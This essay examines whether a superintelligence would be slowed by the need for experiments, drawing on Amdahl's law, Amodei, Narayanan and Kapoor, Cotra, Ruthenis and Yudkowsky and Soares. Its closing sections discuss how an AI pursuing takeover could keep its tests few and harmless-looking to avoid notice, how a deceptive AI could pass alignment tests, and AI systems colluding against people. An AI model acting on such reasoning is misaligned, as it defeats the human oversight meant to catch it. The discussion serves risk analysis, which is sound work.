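Suppose someone wants to build a new kind of bridge, and other engineers would first test 50 models in a wind tunnel. The builder might manage with:

- No experiments. Existing records are enough to work everything out.
- Far fewer experiments. Two models are enough.
- The same number of experiments, but faster. All 50 models go into wind tunnels at once.
- Success at the first full attempt. The first real bridge stays up, however many models came before it.

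Hardly anyone claims that a superintelligence could solve every problem without experiments. Kelly argues against that idea in his essay on thinkism, and Yudkowsky came close to it with his example of the falling apple. But in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede that even brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for results. They expect a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments, to run them faster, and sometimes to skip them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also expects faster and better-chosen experiments, but thinks some will always have to be done one after another. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, argues that a superintelligence could succeed at its first attempt even in a field that is new to it.

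Showing that a superintelligence would need some experiments doesn't show that its first full attempt would fail, because it could run smaller tests beforehand. A bridge can stand the first time it is built after 10,000 tests of cables and soil, while a planner who cuts the number of tests from 50 to two may still build one that falls.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a shopping trip that takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast.

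The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967, and the rule is now called Amdahl's law. If waiting takes up a share *w* of a project, and the rest is thinking that becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

If a tenth of the project is waiting and thinking becomes a thousand times faster, *S* is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9.

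| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

The first row matches the production function for AI research at an elasticity of 0.5, which also has a ceiling of 2.

The formula assumes that the waiting never shrinks. If waiting originally took a tenth of the project's time and thinking is already a thousand times faster, making it a million times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 9.9 to 10. Cutting the waiting to a fifth of its original length instead raises it to about 48. A fast thinker therefore has a strong reason to look for ways to shorten the waiting, and plenty of time to do so, since at 10,000 times human speed a one-day experiment would seem to last 27 years.

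### Limits outside the mind

Kelly argues that a superintelligence would still need data and calendar time. Kelly wrote in an essay in The Technium that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that models of living cells have to be checked against real cells, which live at their own pace. The claim about physicists is too strong, because they might find something new in old collider data. Kelly ruled out instant results but hoped that AI would greatly speed up discovery. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later version of the essay in The Technium, adds that solving problems takes imagination and perseverance. A superintelligence could presumably have both, so data and time remain the real obstacles.

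Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), tried to estimate how much these obstacles matter. The essay imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Just as extra pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes, extra intelligence doesn't help when something else is scarce. Amodei lists five things that could limit its value:

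- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at their own rate and many experiments build on earlier ones
- missing data
- complexity, including chaos, which even a powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead
- human constraints, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

Amodei guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That is a tenfold speed-up, the most Amdahl's law allows if a tenth of the work can't be sped up. Amodei is also open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but "very skeptical" about 100 years of progress in one. These views are consistent if some experiments have to be done in sequence, even though 1,000 years in 5 to 10 is at least as fast a rate as 100 years in one. Suppose that each discovery takes five year-long experiments in a row, and that laboratories can work on any number of discoveries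 at once. They would have no discoveries after one year, but could have thousands after five. More laboratories could work on more discoveries, but each discovery would still take five years unless someone skipped an experiment or made one faster.

To show that intelligence matters, Amodei argues that a few techniques drive most progress in biology, that the same researchers often find several of them, and that many could have been found years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Amodei says it had been known since the 1980s and that people took another 25 years to see its use. But in 1987 researchers had reported only some strange repeated sequences. In 2005 others compared sequences in databases and noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched viruses. A more perceptive researcher might have noticed this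 somewhat earlier. Laboratory experiments showed in 2007 that the system protects bacteria, and experiments in 2011 revealed one of its essential parts. Better thinking could therefore have saved only some of the 25 years.

Amodei has since largely repeated this view. Comments on *Dario probably doesn’t believe in superintelligence* (2026) quote a New York Times interview in which he spoke of "diminishing returns to intelligence" and said of some biological problems that "you just have to try things". In the same interview, he said that an AI that didn't have to care about people might go to Mars and build its own society there. So part of the limit on speed comes from respecting laws and people's wishes, and would not apply to an AI that ignored them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei mostly stands by his earlier forecasts of rapid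 progress.

A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways around most of these bottlenecks. This doubt is a good reason to distrust any precise ceiling, including the tenfold one, but it doesn't show that a way around exists.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on what happens after an AI method works. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, early adoption, and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. They say each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect AI to transform society over decades.

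In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra and Narayanan discuss why learning may be slow. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent meets many unusual cases only in real use, and people may not want to be experimented on while it learns. Narayanan named several results that would count against this view, including AI that applies what it learned in games to open-ended tasks, and a convincing simulation. An agent that could reliably plan a wedding, even slowly and at great expense, would be "super convincing".

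Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) adds that an AI couldn't remove these limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside the AI. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections. The near-tie between professionals and bots on Metaculus is so far consistent with this prediction. They wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides expected AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, unless someone builds a much more general AI first. But AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea of strict speed limits.

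Cotra replies to Narayanan that these limits depend on who uses the AI. Some hospitals and law firms may take decades to adopt it, but its first drastic effects could come from the least cautious users, such as criminals, who don't wait for regulators. AI companies could also use it mainly for their own research, where they set the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for the economy as a whole than for the earliest dangers.

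### Six ways to trade thought for tests

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways in which more thought can reduce the waiting. Each works only under certain conditions.

The first way to avoid a new experiment is to get the answer from old data, which works if the data contain it. The facts Einstein had about falling objects ruled out many theories, but nobody could tell cause from effect using readings from the undisturbed pump, however many they took. Yudkowsky and Soares mention robots that learn skills in simulation. Such training works when programmers know the mechanics well enough and can vary whatever they don't know, such as the friction of a floor, across a wide enough range.

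Another way to reduce trial and error is to replace a slow test with a faster one that is just as reliable. Showing that it is as reliable usually requires comparing the two. Doctors once expected drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to save lives after a heart attack, since patients with such heartbeats died more often. In 1989 a large American trial found that two of these drugs suppressed the heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. Without the trial, doctors would have judged the drugs by their effect on heartbeats, which is faster to measure than their effect on deaths.

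A planner can also run many quick, unreliable tests at once and combine the results. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 tests has a tenth of the typical error of one. But if the errors of any two tests have a correlation *r*, then *n* tests are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 tests are worth 3.3, and a million are worth hardly any more. Giving fialuridine to more mice wouldn't have revealed the danger to people, because the mice all lacked the same feature of human cells.

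Another option is to test several things at once and work out their separate effects afterwards. For example, weighing eight parcels one at a time on a two-pan balance takes eight weighings and gives each weight with the error of a single weighing. If all eight parcels are on the balance every time, in eight well-chosen arrangements, algebra gives each weight as precisely as if that parcel had been weighed eight times on its own. This works because weights add up. The effects of genes often don't, so a biologist who changes many genes at once may need further tests to find out which combination mattered.

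Better equipment can speed up experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, for example, getting many candidate drugs from a single laboratory order. But the new equipment also has to be invented, and someone has to use the old, slow equipment to get it working.

Finally, a designer can list the ten best guesses about an unknown and build something that works whichever is right. This works only if the right answer is on the list and one design can cover all ten guesses. If a project has 20 independent unknowns and each list has a 95% chance of including the right answer, the chance that all 20 lists do is 36%. At 99% per list, it is 82%.

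Yudkowsky and Soares give GPS as an example. A test satellite launched in 1977 had an atomic clock and a device that could correct its rate for relativity. This differs slightly from their account, in which the satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Engineers left the correction off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by almost exactly the amount Einstein's theory predicted, and switched the correction on. They had prepared for both possibilities, so neither result would have ruined the satellite, but they still used an experiment to choose between them.

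Most of these methods rely on knowledge from earlier experiments. They should therefore save the most time in fields that people already understand well.

### The genome and the space probes

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the Human Genome Project, which planned to spend 15 years and $3 billion reading human DNA. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. They say the project mapped most of the genome in its final two years, using improved methods and equipment. (The main burst actually came before the draft of June 2000, nearly three years before the end.)

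The project is good evidence that people can speed up experiments, but it didn't replace measurement with thought. Laboratories ran many faster machines in parallel and read each stretch of DNA several times. The task was also unusually easy to divide, because each laboratory could read its part of the genome without waiting for the others.

About 8% of the human genome sequence was still missing in 2003. Much of the missing part was long stretches of repeated DNA, and sequencing machines could read only short fragments. Different arrangements of the repeats would have produced the same fragments, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't have worked out the right arrangement from the fragments. Researchers filled nearly all the gaps by 2022, using machines that read much longer pieces.

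Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes, as evidence that people replace tests with thought when tests are expensive. Programmers can release something that half works and then repair it, whereas a probe is so expensive to launch that engineers spend years getting it right.

The record of space probes is mixed. NASA's first six Ranger missions to the Moon failed before the seventh succeeded in 1964. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because one program produced results in imperial units and another treated them as metric. A more careful reasoner could have caught that mistake without an experiment.

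The landing of the Curiosity rover in 2012 is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares. A hovering platform lowered the rover to the surface of Mars on cables. Engineers couldn't rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where the gravity and air are different. It still worked the first time, because they had tested the parachute, radar and engines separately and had decades of data from earlier missions.

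### Can knowledge replace practice?

Ruthenis (2023) makes a more general argument in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*. It concerns heuristics, or rules of thumb about which action tends to work:

1. Whether an action tends to achieve a goal depends on the goal and on how the environment works.
2. Anyone who knows both can therefore work out the heuristic by thinking.
3. Practice helps only by revealing how the environment works. To someone who already knows that, it adds no information.

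Someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can work out without playing a game that the centre is a good first move, because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and the middle of an edge on two. Ruthenis accepts that practice is often the most efficient way to learn about an environment, but thinks people mistake this for proof that it is the only way. A superintelligence would be much better at this kind of abstract reasoning, so Ruthenis expects it to succeed in unfamiliar fields on the first try.

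The argument is sound for someone who already knows the laws and the state of the system and only needs to work out the consequences. Even then, practice can be a good way to calculate them. AlphaGo Zero knew the rules of Go but still played millions of games against itself to become strong. It could play these games inside a computer because people had invented the rules. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on the same question, argues that this success doesn't extend to the real world, where no such simulation supplies unlimited data.

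Commenters object that Ruthenis assumes what is in dispute, that the reasoner already knows how the environment works. One says that believers in experience don't reject theory and only insist on some contact with reality, and notes that the essay gives no example of a major technology developed without such contact. Another argues that nobody can simulate everything from the laws of physics, so people need experiments to build simpler models that a computer can handle.

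A third commenter, discussing Heninger's pinball essay, argues that even an "infinite superintelligence" couldn't play like an expert given only a photo of an unfamiliar table, because the photo doesn't show how worn the bumpers are or where the surface is uneven. But it wouldn't need thousands of practice games, because it could roll a ball across the table from several directions and measure the path with a camera. The commenter concludes that a superintelligence could reduce the number of experiments needed, but never to zero.

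Ruthenis replies that this supports the essay, since measuring with sensors isn't practice. Ruthenis also says engineers could learn what they need from small experiments, including some that don't involve rockets, and then build a working rocket on the first try. This is a reasonable defence of first-attempt success, but the engineers would still need experiments.

Ruthenis also argues that existing data may contain the answers to questions that seem to need new tests. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, found patterns in old data that people had missed. But scientists had first measured many protein structures in laboratories, and comparable data may not exist for a technology that nobody has built.

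A commenter on *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* similarly asked why anyone would need experiments in principle if the known laws of physics fit on a postcard. Others answered that the laws don't specify the starting point, so even a reasoner with enough computing power to derive biology from physics would still need to know what a dog is.

### Would a dangerous project fail in public?

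If a superintelligence had to learn by trial and error, people might see its failed attempts at a dangerous project and stop it in time. *Limits to Learning* argues that an AI trying to take over the world would have to gather data "by trying and conspicuously failing". The AI couldn't avoid this by hiding its attempts, because it would have to learn how to hide them by trial and error too.

This makes a quick, silent success less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a warning. The necessary tests may look nothing like the final project, as with Ruthenis's rocket. They may resemble ordinary research, or use knowledge that other people gained for harmless reasons. People have also written a great deal about deception, so an AI wouldn't have to learn concealment from scratch.

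Even if a superintelligence couldn't avoid testing entirely, needing fewer tests would make its testing harder to notice. Suppose observers have a 2% chance of noticing each test, independently of the others. They would have a 98% chance of noticing at least one test out of 200, but a 33% chance if there were 20. An AI that chose tests that looked harmless would lower these chances further, and anyone who noticed a test would still have to understand what it meant.

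The United States used its first uranium bomb in August 1945 without having tested a complete one. Scientists had spent years on experiments with its materials and parts, but outsiders saw no failed bombs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected a secret project because American physicists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. Anyone watching for a dangerous project should therefore look for unusual purchases, construction and secrecy as well as failures.

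Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how much warning to expect from AI. Narayanan expects gradual change and says that if a warning is missing, it is most likely because people weren't measuring the right things. Cotra worries that companies could develop very capable systems through internal use and simulation before the public has seen anything similar. Both support more openness about how companies use AI internally. Narayanan says that evidence of AI systems making broad decisions inside companies, such as moving large sums of money, would substantially change his view.

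### Aligning a system without practice

The same question applies to alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Ruthenis argues that if thought can replace practice, people could in principle solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. But succeeding at a first attempt would be harder for them than for the superintelligence, which would be much better at this kind of thinking.

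Trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a misaligned superintelligence would leave no second chance. They use space probes to illustrate how hard it is to succeed on the first try. The Curiosity rover's engineers knew the laws of motion and could test each part, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a system's goals will change as it becomes more capable.

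One of Ruthenis's critics thinks the real disagreement is about whether people will have to align systems only slightly more capable than themselves before they face a vastly superior one. If so, they can practise on the weaker systems. How much they learn depends on how well the behaviour of those systems predicts the behaviour of stronger ones.

Deception makes an AI's goals harder to test. An AI that shares its makers' goals and one that only pretends to might both behave well in a test. If they are equally likely to pass, the result doesn't help distinguish them. Researchers need tests in which the two would behave differently, or ways to examine the system's internal workings.

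Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first aligning it, and to them this doesn't seem particularly hard. The AI Futures Project disagrees that control alone is enough. Narayanan prefers that people build defences against weak systems and strengthen those defences as AI improves, because if a safeguard first fails against a very strong system, there is no time to practise. Cotra doubts that this will always work, since defenders may have to rely on AI systems that could cooperate with one another against people.

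A commenter on Ruthenis's essay describes two ways in which learning from weaker systems could fail. In the first, weaker systems seem safe and the problem appears only when an AI surpasses people, so earlier tests give no warning. In the second, weaker systems deceive people and cause a series of smaller disasters, but companies keep building stronger ones anyway. A better theory or test might prevent the first failure, but the second would happen even though the smaller disasters had already shown the danger.
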